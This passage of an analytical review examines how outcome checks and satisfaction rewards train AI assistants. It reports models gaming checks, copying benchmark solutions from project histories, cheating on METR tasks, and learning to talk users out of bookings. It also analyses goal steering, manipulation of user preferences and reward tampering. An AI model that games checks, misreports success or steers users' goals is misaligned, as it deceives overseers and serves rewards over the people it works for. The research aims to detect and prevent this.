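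This is very rough. The figures for the larger topics are for mid-2025, because writing's share of use was shrinking while the shares of information-seeking and multimedia were growing. The figures for programming, mathematics and self-expression are averages over the whole period. Creative ideas belong with matters of judgement, but the paper's text doesn't give their share separately.

Most topics also include tasks from more than one class. Chatterji and colleagues count a message as seeking information if the answer should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, while a workout plan for a particular runner counts as practical guidance. But the information topic also includes recipes and shopping, where the best answer depends partly on taste, so 27% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Writing, on the other hand, is partly checkable, since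 about two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to change or condense text that the user supplies. A program can't check whether a translation reads well, but a careful judge can find a missing sentence by comparing it with the original.

Users ask for information or advice in 49% of the same messages, ask the assistant to do something in 40%, and only express a view or feeling in 11%. Messages in the last group have no outcome to check.

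More recent data show much the same pattern of use. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the leading uses, and multimedia has reached 7.8%. People are more than twice as likely to ask for a finished task at work as outside it. However, these figures leave out much of the use that is easiest to check. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers messages up to September 2026, excludes company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI expects this to understate technical use.

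Claude's users are more technical. Anthropic's June report classifies conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, an agent for office work, by what they produce. Explanations make up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Anthropic's March report put computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. The two reports cover different months and slightly different products, but much of the gap is probably because the June figures count outputs and the March figure counts tasks. For example, a conversation about why a program crashes is a computing task but may produce only an explanation.

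Code accounts for between a twentieth and a third of what people ask a chatbot, depending on the product and the definition. Questions with a factual answer might add another quarter. For ChatGPT's consumers, that leaves more than half of messages without an easy check. Even AI companies rarely have one for real conversations. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated how successful Claude had been by asking Claude about the transcripts. The estimate is therefore an LLM judge's opinion of conversations whose results it mostly couldn't see.

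### Rubrics

Developers have tried to cover more requests with rubrics. A rubric is a list of specific things that a good answer should contain or avoid, and an LLM judge decides which of them apply. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does this for 5,000 conversations about health, with 48,562 criteria that it developed with 262 physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubric scores to train models in medicine and science. A typical score is

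S = Σ wᵢyᵢ / (sum of the positive wᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the number of points for that criterion, which is negative for things the answer should avoid.

Suppose a user has burned a hand on a pan. The rubric gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for asking how large the burn is, and −6 for recommending butter. An answer that mentions only the water scores 5/8. If it also recommends butter, it scores −1/8.

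Whether this is still an outcome reward depends on the criteria. "The trip costs less than £900" is a fact about the finished itinerary. The judge only has to read it, and anyone can correct the judge by adding up the prices. "Advises cool running water" is a fact about the reply, and careful readers would agree on it, but the outcome that matters is how the burn heals. The points reflect what physicians predict will help. Their prediction is far better informed than a patient's rating at the end of the chat, but the score would be the same if the patient got worse.

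A score for criteria such as "explains clearly" or "shows suitable empathy" reflects the judge's opinion rather than the user's. CollabLLM's interactivity score was of this kind, and it accounted for much of that model's reward on document editing. Such a score isn't verifiable just because it comes from a checklist, and a developer who uses it as a reward is training the model on the judge's preferences.

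The weights are a matter of opinion even when every criterion is factual. An answer that mentions only the water scores 5/8, and one that only asks about the size of the burn scores 3/8. Swapping the two weights would reverse that order. Rubrics also favour longer answers, because a longer answer can meet more of the positive criteria and loses points only if it meets a negative one.

Judges also misread transcripts. In GAUGE, the supervisor judge was given the customer's goal and every tool call, yet a fifth of the conversations it approved had failed. A rubric of narrow criteria should be easier to apply than a general question about whether the task succeeded, but it can't help the judge check a result that the transcript doesn't contain.

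### Tests that fail correct programs

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 suggest that the checks for code are worse than most people had assumed, though they should be the best if code is the easiest case.

SWE-bench takes problems from real open-source projects and checks an agent's solutions with the projects' own tests. Some of the original tasks were impossible, so OpenAI helped produce a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score on this version had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

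The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it selected for being troublesome, so it is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty, or about 16%. If none of its solutions happened to pass the faulty tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only about 3 points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

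OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. Model scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it in the same way and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks could be too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real projects that were not designed as tests.

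If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Broken tasks aren't necessarily impossible. The model might have guessed what an over-strict test required, or it might have found out in some other way. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks.

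Random errors in a check would be a fairly mild problem for training. Suppose that a check fails correct attempts with probability a and passes incorrect ones with probability e, whatever the agent did to get there. On average, a success then earns 1 − a and a failure earns e, so success is worth

1 − a − e

more than failure. With a at 0.3 and e at 0.1, the difference is 0.6. The model learns more slowly than with a perfect check but in the right direction.

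Faulty tests make systematic errors. If a test requires a function name that the task description never mentions, it fails every solution that uses a different name, however good. When all eight attempts at the task fail, GRPO provides no training signal, and the only loss is some wasted computing. When one attempt happens to use the right name, training strongly reinforces it and discourages the other seven, which may have been just as good. Over many such tasks, a model could learn to guess the unstated requirements, or to recall them from earlier training. The Verified audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

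### Credit for doing nothing, or too much

Checks can also be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, found that an agent that gave only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. The airline's rules forbid many customer requests, and in those tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore passes, just like one that explains the rule to the customer.

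τ-bench's search for required information catches silence only in tasks where the customer needs to hear a particular fact, and Zhao and colleagues trained without that search. Their agents evidently didn't settle for silence, but an agent that can't yet tell a forbidden request from a permitted one has a real incentive to. If it completes fewer than 38% of tasks by trying, it scores higher by not trying. A developer can find these tasks cheaply by running a do-nothing agent before training and looking at what it passes.

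Unrequested actions are harder to catch because many benchmarks check only for one particular change, such as a new booking. Ullrich and colleagues point out that an agent could buy the right flight, send the customer's credit card details to a third party, and still pass. Rewarding the agent for copying a human demonstration would prevent this, but it would also penalise the many other legitimate ways of buying a flight.

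OpenApps instead compares the complete state of the apps with a target state, much as τ-bench compares databases. The state includes every calendar event and every message. If the task is to add milk to a to-do list and the agent also deletes a meeting, the states differ and the reward is 0.

Because the check is so strict, the developer must describe the one correct state exactly. An agent that writes "Get milk" where the target has "Buy milk" may have done what the user wanted and still fail. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions in τ-bench until only one result was correct, but real users don't write requests that precisely.

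A full comparison also covers only what the state records. Ullrich and colleagues say that their rewards can't be gamed through harmful side tasks, which is plausible in an isolated set of apps where a message to a stranger would be recorded. On the open web, no one has a complete state to compare. Even in a closed system, the comparison would miss side effects that don't change the state, such as an agent reading private messages it had no reason to open.

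Even when a check is correct, an agent's results on one version of a system may also be a poor guide to its results on another. Ullrich and colleagues ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 simple tasks while varying the apps' colours, fonts, language and content. One small model, Kimi-VL-3B, had an average success rate of 63% on one version and 4% on another. Its successes on the easier version were real, but a developer who tested only that version would have badly overestimated how well the model could use the apps.

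### Passing without doing the task

Check gaming means passing a success check without doing the task the check is meant to verify. An agent might look up the expected answer instead of working it out, write a program that handles only the cases it expects to be tested, or interfere with the scoring. The do-nothing agent shows that an agent can also pass without doing the task or deliberately cheating, and training reinforces whatever behavior earned the reward in either case.

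The formula for satisfaction rewards has an exact counterpart here. Let c be the check's score and r be whether the agent really did the task. A small training step changes the frequency of a behaviour b by roughly

η × Cov(c, b) = η × Cov(r, b) + η × Cov(c − r, b).

The last term comes from the check's mistakes. It is zero when the mistakes are unrelated to the behaviour and positive when the behaviour tends to produce undeserved passes.

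GRPO reinforces gaming more strongly on hard tasks. If a share p of the attempts at a task pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Suppose the model games the check in one of eight attempts. If the other seven are honest and fail, the gamed attempt has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. If six of the other seven pass honestly, its advantage is only 0.38. The gamed attempt therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement on the task the model can't yet do, which is the kind a developer most wants it to learn.

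Giving gamed attempts a score of zero works only if someone recognises them. Attempts that go unnoticed keep their reward, so training favours the kinds of gaming that are hardest to spot. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking claims, the model learned to talk users out of booking.

How evaluators count the cheating they detect also matters a great deal. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

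Part of this range probably comes from how the horizon is defined. It is the task length at which a fitted curve of success rates crosses 50%. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, relabelling a modest number of long attempts can change the horizon a lot. But specialists had designed the checks on these tasks for measurement, and they still could not say within a factor of 20 how capable the model was. A developer who trains on such checks is in a worse position, because every undetected cheat makes the model more likely to cheat again.

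### Somebody else's goal

Developers can fix many of these faults by loosening over-strict tests, comparing the full state, and reading samples of the attempts that pass. Even a check without technical faults would still measure success at the goal the check's author wrote down, which may not be the user's goal.

The coding audits are partly about checks that reject reasonable work. The tests in SWE-bench reflect decisions that the project's developers made when they solved the problem. Someone who reads only the description might reasonably decide differently and fail the test. PersonaCUABench also counted agents as failing when they stopped because the user had asked them to.

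Checking whether an assistant did what the user wanted is easier when researchers invent the user. In τ-bench, the simulated customer has a written instruction that determines the correct state of the database. With real customers, the developer has to infer the goal from the conversation before checking anything, and any mistake in that inference carries over into the reward. An assistant that misunderstood the request might pass a check based on the same misunderstanding.

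Checking gets harder the more the user leaves open. In its June report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself in each kind of conversation, from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and short factual answers scored lowest, since the request largely determines the result. Apps, websites, games and presentations were among the highest. Code counts as checkable because tests can establish, for example, that a website loads and its buttons work. But tests can't establish that it is the website the user had in mind, so most of Claude's decisions may go unchecked.

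Even for one kind of output, a single check won't suit everyone. Of the conversations in which Claude produces a plan or strategy, 44% are for work and 49% are personal. The work plans are mostly business or content strategies, while the personal ones are often travel itineraries and workout schedules. Two people who ask for an itinerary may want opposite things, one to see as much as possible and the other to get some rest.

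Many users also settle the details as they go. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, and a check written from the opening message would miss anything the user added later. The developer could have the assistant list the requirements and ask the user to confirm them before the work begins. The check would then measure whether the work meets that user's own goal, as long as the goal doesn't change.

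## Can an outcome reward still pay for changing what the user wants?

Users often change their request partway through a conversation, sometimes because of what the assistant says. If the assistant tells a traveller that a flight is full and they choose a later one, the change serves them. If it talks them into the later flight because that booking is more likely to go through, it is goal steering, which means changing a request because the new one scores better rather than because it serves the user better. An outcome reward can also encourage this, depending mostly on whether the success check uses the user's original goal or their final one.

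### The first request or the last

Suppose a user asks for a task that the assistant completes 40% of the time. The assistant completes an easier alternative 90% of the time, and half of users switch when it suggests the alternative. The table shows the average reward for each way of responding.

| | Check uses the final goal | Check uses the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the original request | 0.40 | 0.40 |
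| Suggest the alternative first | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |

Training makes the suggestion more common if the check uses the final goal. The gain equals the share of users who accept multiplied by the difference in success rates, so even a low acceptance rate produces some gain. If the check uses the original goal, training discourages the suggestion, because every user who switches counts as a failure, however well the alternative turns out.

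Switching can benefit the user. If the alternative is worth a fraction w of the original to them, switching gives them 0.9w on average and staying gives them 0.4, so they gain from switching whenever w is above about 0.44. A flight two hours later is probably worth that much, but one the day after the wedding isn't. A pass-or-fail check gives 1 for either booking, so the assistant gains as much from suggesting a useless substitute as a good one.

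Scoring against the original goal has a drawback when the request is impossible, because every attempt scores 0. An assistant that finds the user another flight scores no higher than one that gives up, whereas a check on the final goal would give the first assistant 0.45 on average. A developer who keeps the goal fixed to prevent steering therefore also stops rewarding some of the most useful help an assistant can give. τ-bench avoids this by writing fallbacks into the customer's instructions. For example, Mei Davis's instructions include what she wants if the shop can't do both the return and the exchange.

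### Requests that drop out of the count

An assistant can also raise its success rate by getting people to give up. Suppose it receives 100 requests and succeeds at 54 of the 60 easy ones and 16 of the 40 hard ones, for a success rate of 70%. If it instead persuades half of the users with hard requests to give up, the developer might exclude those 20 conversations because they have no result to check. The assistant still succeeds at 54 easy requests, but at only 8 of the 20 remaining hard ones. Its success rate rises to 62/80, or 77.5%, although eight fewer people got what they asked for.

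The main danger here is that a developer who chooses between versions of a model by success rate would release the one that discourages people. GRPO is less exposed because it compares attempts only within a task, and an attempt the developer has left out reinforces nothing. A training method that compared each attempt with the average over all tasks would be riskier. Attempts at hard tasks usually fall below that average, so the model would avoid a penalty by talking the user out of trying.

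Counting withdrawn requests as failures corrects the rate, which falls to 62% in the example. But some people withdraw for good reasons, such as learning that a ticket is non-refundable. If every withdrawal lowers the assistant's reward, the assistant has an incentive to keep them from withdrawing.

### Getting the user to go along

The same pressure exists whenever a task needs the user's cooperation, such as approving a payment, reading out a code or restarting a phone, even if the goal never changes. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to buy something, and 30 of them hesitate when they hear that the price has gone up. An assistant that treats hesitation as a no completes 70 purchases, while one that presses those 30 and persuades half of them completes 85. A check on the original goal records 15 more successes but doesn't show which of those 15 users were glad to have been pressed.

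*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the check uses her first request, the assistant earns its reward by refusing and by saying whatever makes her drop the subject. If the check uses her last request, the assistant earns its reward by ordering, and soothing her worries about her health earlier would have helped it do so. Alice might be happy with that outcome, but her earlier self would have been horrified by it.

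### Whose preferences should count?

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. An ordinary decision problem has one reward function. Theirs has a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The score for H steps is

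Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s_t is the state of the world at step t and a_t is the AI's action. The designer has to decide which θ to use at each step. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. Showing them the first time scores −100. But it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each further one at +100.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose θ.

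| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The AI makes people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had at each step without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on their natural course, and may still influence them badly |
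| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but preferences must develop as they would without the AI | Often the AI may do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current one, ignoring later steps | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often the AI may do nothing |

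Final reward comes closest to checking the user's final goal, and initial reward to checking the original one. Final reward favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist even when only one step counts, because only his later self judges the result. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward favours keeping him one, and pulling him back if he loses interest. Initial reward can also favour changing someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he turns out to hate, and keeps him there.

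Under real-time reward, whether influencing Bob is worthwhile depends on the length of the episode. It scores −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so it becomes worthwhile only at the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for two possible states of mind when the change can't be reversed. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, the AI does best over a long enough period by causing the change. Short episodes would prevent this, but a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust later. For an assistant, short episodes would also remove the reward for clarifying questions, since a question on turn two, like an attempt to influence the user on turn two, is rewarded later.

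ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as having no AI. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no other passing policy scores higher by some evaluations and lower by none. This doesn't settle the running example. Suppose that without an assistant the user gets neither the original request nor the alternative, so both goals score 0. Steering scores 0.20 by the original goal and 0.45 by the new one, while attempting the original request scores 0.40 and 0. Both pass, and neither beats the other on both goals, so ParetoUD doesn't choose between them. But if the user could have managed the original request alone 30% of the time, steering's 0.20 by the original goal would fall below the 0.30 for having no assistant, and ParetoUD would rule steering out.

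Carroll and colleagues use toy examples, and only to prove that each objective can fail. The examples also assume that the designer knows the person's possible states of mind and what would happen without the AI. People in the model have no direct way to express a preference about being influenced, so it leaves out the objection that many people would make first. The most serious difficulty, which the paper itself raises, is that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with piano practice that Bob hates until he can play, the same numbers describe a good teacher, and a formula based only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike.

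### Taking away the reason to steer

Other researchers have tried to avoid ranking people's preferences by removing the AI's incentive to change them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects. The AI can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the AI's decision through that variable to the reward. If a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, one path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. For example, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

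They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. Changing the real user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. The equivalent for an assistant would be to judge the result with a model of the user as they were at the start, but this brings back the problem of impossible requests. The model must also represent the original user accurately. If its training data include people whom earlier posts had already influenced, it will have learned some of that influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

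*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether the remedy works. Developers commonly build such a model from past users' clicks, so people's reactions to recommendations affect the model's predictions, which in turn affect what the system recommends. On one plausible reading, the system still adapts its behaviour to how it influences people, so its influence is still goal-directed. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as its proxy. For example, an assistant might have no incentive to change a user's goal but a strong incentive to get the user to confirm a list of requirements, and the easiest list to confirm and then fulfil may not be what the user wanted.

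An AI might also have an incentive to control the user's corrections. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an agent on a grid is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. If the agent judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, its best plan is to avoid the user and collect rocks. If it plans as though no correction were coming, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. An assistant scored on the user's first request is in a similar position to the agent that avoids the user, because asking "Is this still what you want?" can only make it less likely to earn the reward.

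One solution in the same paper is to use the reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. For an assistant, this policy might be to report the facts and options without recommending any. If the flight is full, the user would have learned this and chosen another, so the check uses their new choice. If the assistant talked the user out of an available flight they would otherwise have kept, the check still uses that flight. This handles both halves of the running example better than checking against either the user's first goal or their last. But somebody has to predict what the user would have chosen. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, if a traveller remembers a meeting only because of a chance remark by the assistant, the resulting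 change of plan would not count.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes several of these ideas. It calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what that part should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. The paper's objective gives the AI credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part. It treats that part as if the AI had taken some default action.

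They illustrate this with an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path because the way is clear.

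With "attempt the original request" as the default action, this objective scores a suggestion to switch as if the user had kept the original goal. The suggestion earns 0.40, the same as the assistant earns without it, whereas checking the original goal cuts the reward to 0.20. If the user changes their mind anyway, the assistant takes the new goal as given in its next decision, so it can book the alternative. The default action matters a great deal when the original request is impossible. If the default is to try the booking without comment, the assistant earns nothing for telling the user that the flight is full, but if the default is to report the problem, the user's reaction to the news counts.

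An AI without an incentive to influence people may still do so as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The objective slowed this drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An assistant can have a similar effect, because describing an option in detail can make it more attractive. The objective is also hard to apply when an action has effects over several steps, as in a conversation, because experiments alone can't determine how much of the effect went through the delicate part. A developer can calculate this in a simulation. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

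### A check that follows the user

Choosing whether to reward the user's first goal or their last is much easier when researchers control what is possible. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi et al., 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated versions of nine popular apps, including Amazon and Spotify. In one example, a user wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size, but the larger size is out of stock. The agent should report this and ask what the user would like instead. The simulated user answers from a list of questions and answers the researchers wrote in advance, and the success check tests for the revised goal instead of the impossible one.

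This rewards the agent for helping with an impossible request. It should give the agent no reason to call a possible request impossible, because the researchers have written no alternative for possible requests and the check still expects the original result. Other tasks require the user's approval, for instance because a price has risen. The user's decision is on the list too, so pressing the user won't change it, and the check tests whether the agent asked. Current models often fail the paper's tasks. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of them. One that used GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, and 78.1% when it had the user's information from the start.

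AppWorld-UL can't be used to observe steering because its controls prevent it. If an agent asks about something that isn't on the list, the simulated user deflects the question, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself, so nothing the agent says can give this user a new wish. With real customers, nobody has written down the acceptable alternative in advance. A developer would have to take it from the transcript, after the assistant has had a chance to influence it.

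### When the goal belongs to the seller

An objective check can still measure the success of someone other than the user. For example, a company can read from its database whether a customer bought something, without asking anyone's opinion, so "conversion" fits the definition of an outcome reward. But the purchase was the seller's goal, and the customer may not have shared it before the conversation.

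*One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports ByteDance's test of a system called MORE on users of its app Douyin. In one setting, the system phones people with offers that involve loans and coupons. Conversion here means completing a transaction in the app on the same day. Over 14 days, the relative gain in conversion over a scripted system was 16.53% overall and 30.09% among people who were successfully contacted.

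ByteDance trained MORE on an LLM judge's scores for qualities such as naturalness and faithfulness to the conversation, on similarity to reference replies, and on exercises in recalling the customer's details and calculating with them. Conversion was not the reward, so the result doesn't show that rewarding sales teaches a model to apply pressure. A system that speaks naturally and gets the interest rate right would probably sell more than a script even without pressure.

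A second test gives a better idea of what a conversion reward would reinforce. ByteDance compared automated calls with calls by human agents and with no call. The automated system achieved about 89% of the human agents' conversion rate and about 60% of the increase that they produced over no call. If h is the rate with human agents and b is the rate with no call, then

0.89h − b = 0.6(h − b),

so b is about 0.73h. On these rounded figures, roughly four in five of the people who bought after an automated call would have bought without one. Such people buy whichever way the call goes, so they don't affect which attempts score above average. Training on conversion would reinforce whatever persuades the remaining fifth. Some of them may have been pleased to hear about a coupon. Others may have taken out a loan that they had no wish for that morning, and conversion counts them all the same.

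ByteDance also reports separate results for two groups of customers. Compared with the scripted system, conversion was 21.50% higher among people who had left the app halfway through an operation, and 32.61% higher among people ByteDance had selected by their profile and likelihood of buying. The second group had shown less sign of wanting anything in particular, so its larger gain is compatible with steering. The groups also differed in other ways, though, so many other explanations are possible.

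### Why nobody has seen it

No published experiment seems to isolate goal steering under an outcome reward. Such an experiment would have to train an assistant on task success or sales, let users change their requests, and show that the training made users switch more often to requests that earn a higher reward. The model that learned to talk users out of booking comes close, but its reward was simulated satisfaction. One of UserRL's settings deliberately rewarded the assistant for changing a simulated user's opinion.

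The other evidence comes from simulated recommender systems. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses the same kind of diagram as Everitt and colleagues, and describes a simulation in which a system polarised users with early recommendations so that its later ones succeeded more consistently. This shows that a learning algorithm can discover such a strategy when it is available. However, clicks are a user signal rather than a verified outcome, and a simulated user who becomes polarised on exposure is very different from a customer booking a flight.

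The usual way of training assistants, with simulated users who have written goals, would hide the effect. Such a user has no reason to accept a substitute, and if it accepts one anyway, the episode scores 0. Training should therefore make steering rarer, and tests with these users will find little of it. Any steering that does occur looks like an ordinary failure in the success rate. This is little reassurance about an assistant that later trains on real conversations, where the developer infers the goal from the whole transcript, which the assistant helped write.

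An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a user who changes their goal for a good reason. Simulated users with fixed goals never do this, so an assistant that would ignore such a change loses no reward. Letting simulated users revise their goals would help with both problems, but the gain from steering depends on how many users accept a suggestion, and a language model playing the user may accept suggestions far more readily than a person would.

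### Telling steering from a change of mind

A developer who wants to reward helpful revisions but not steering needs a way to tell them apart. Three plausible signs of a legitimate revision are that the user learned something new, that the original request was impossible, and that the user still endorses the change later. The table applies these signs to four invented conversations that all end with the user on a later flight than they asked for.

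| What the assistant did | New facts? | Original impossible? | Later endorsement? | Steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported that the flight was full | Yes | Yes | Likely | No |
| Said that it fails at this booking six times in ten | Yes | No | Likely | No |
| Listed only the flight's drawbacks, all of them true | Yes | No | Likely | Yes |
| Praised the user for being flexible until they agreed | No | No | Likely | Yes |

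New facts are a good sign because many people change their request without changing their underlying goal. The traveller still wants to get to Lisbon cheaply and has learned something about how to do it. An LLM judge could check each fact against the log, but the third assistant passes this test because it says nothing false. To catch it, the judge would have to identify what the assistant left out, such as the drawbacks of the later flight. This is much harder than checking what it said.

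Impossibility is the easiest of the three to verify, since a search that finds no seats leaves a record. Requiring it would be too strict, because that would penalize the second assistant for giving an honest estimate of its own chances. An assistant could also manipulate the condition by searching too narrowly or waiting until the last seat has gone. And although an impossible request justifies reconsidering the goal, it doesn't determine what the new goal should be. If the assistant succeeds 60% of the time with the closest substitute and 90% of the time with a worse one, a check on the final goal still favours the worse one.

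Asking users later whether they endorse their choice could reveal regrets that nobody would have predicted during the conversation. But it takes time, and it turns part of the outcome reward back into a rating. It doesn't distinguish between the four travellers in the table, because they all arrive safely and never find out what the other flight would have been like. If the assistant has changed what the person values, their endorsement may result from that influence, as Bob's does. Regret doesn't prove steering either, because someone can freely choose a flight and still wish they hadn't.

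Even together, these signs don't separate the second assistant from the third. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know which flight the user would have chosen after a fair account of both, which is close to the safe policy that Everitt and colleagues use as their standard. Nobody can observe that choice for a single real user, but a developer can estimate it for a large group by giving a random subset a neutral description of their options. If 20% of that subset switch, and 50% of users who talk to the trained assistant switch, then the way the assistant presents the options accounts for about 30 percentage points. This comparison measures the assistant's overall effect but doesn't identify the users it steered, so it can't be used to score any one episode.

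## What happens when the two rewards are compared or combined?

Researchers tried using both rewards long before assistants were language models, since a success check doesn't measure how an agent treated the customer and a rating doesn't reflect failures the customer never saw. Most of the direct comparisons come from older dialogue systems, which chose each turn from a short list of actions such as asking, confirming or informing. These systems couldn't make up a confirmation number, so the comparisons are better evidence of how the two rewards affect the course of a conversation than of whether they encourage lying.

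### An email agent trained on satisfaction

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, trained ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. Its designers didn't know which of several strategies was best. ELVIS could either tell callers what to say at each point or let them take the initiative. It also had three ways to summarize a folder and three ways to handle several matching messages. It chose among these options at random in 219 calls from 73 people, who were looking for information such as the time and place of a meeting.

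The reward was a PARADISE function fitted to the callers' survey answers:

reward = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Recognition measures how well the system understood the caller, and rejections are the share of turns on which it said it hadn't understood. Completion is whether callers *believed* they had finished the task. Walker could have checked the answers they wrote down, but in earlier work callers' belief had predicted satisfaction better than checked answers did. The reward therefore didn't directly measure whether anyone had found the right meeting.

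ELVIS learned to prompt callers at each step, start reading the first matching message immediately, and generally keep its summaries short. Six new people then made 18 calls to the trained system. Their mean satisfaction was 31.7 out of 40, compared with 27.5 in the training calls (p = 0.047), and the share who believed they had finished rose from 85% to 94%. The calls took about a minute longer. The result is modest because the comparison is with a system that chose at random, and the training calls in which ELVIS happened to prompt callers already averaged 28.9.

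Walker argues that a task-completion reward would have shown no difference between the strategies, because callers could finish the tasks with any of them. She didn't train that version, and reported completion did differ a little between the two styles of initiative (87% and 80%). But her reasoning is sound, because when every attempt succeeds, the agent can't learn anything more from a task-completion reward, and only satisfaction is left to improve. The case for a satisfaction reward should therefore get stronger as agents get better at their tasks.

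### Predicting success when reports are unreliable

In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) wanted to reward task success but had no reliable measure of it. They paid people to phone a restaurant information system with an assigned task, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the north of the city, and checked each call against that task. In at least a fifth of calls, the caller strayed from the task, so the check recorded a failure even though the system had provided everything the caller asked for. Callers' own ratings were noisy, and systems trained on them learned slowly and badly. The researchers had therefore trained only on calls where the check and the caller's rating agreed. That isn't possible with real customers, who have no assigned task to check against.

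To solve this, Su and colleagues trained a neural network to predict success from the course of the call, using simulated calls, where the goal is known. After training on 18,000 of these, it was right more than 93% of the time on new ones. They then used its predictions as the reward for a system that learned from 500 calls with people recruited online. A comparison system, trained with the earlier method, needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones.

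In 600 test calls, people reported success 89.5% of the time with the network's reward and 84.9% with the old method. The standard errors are 1.7 and 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The results support the claim in Su and colleagues' abstract that the network did at least as well, but not the claim in their conclusions that it did slightly better.

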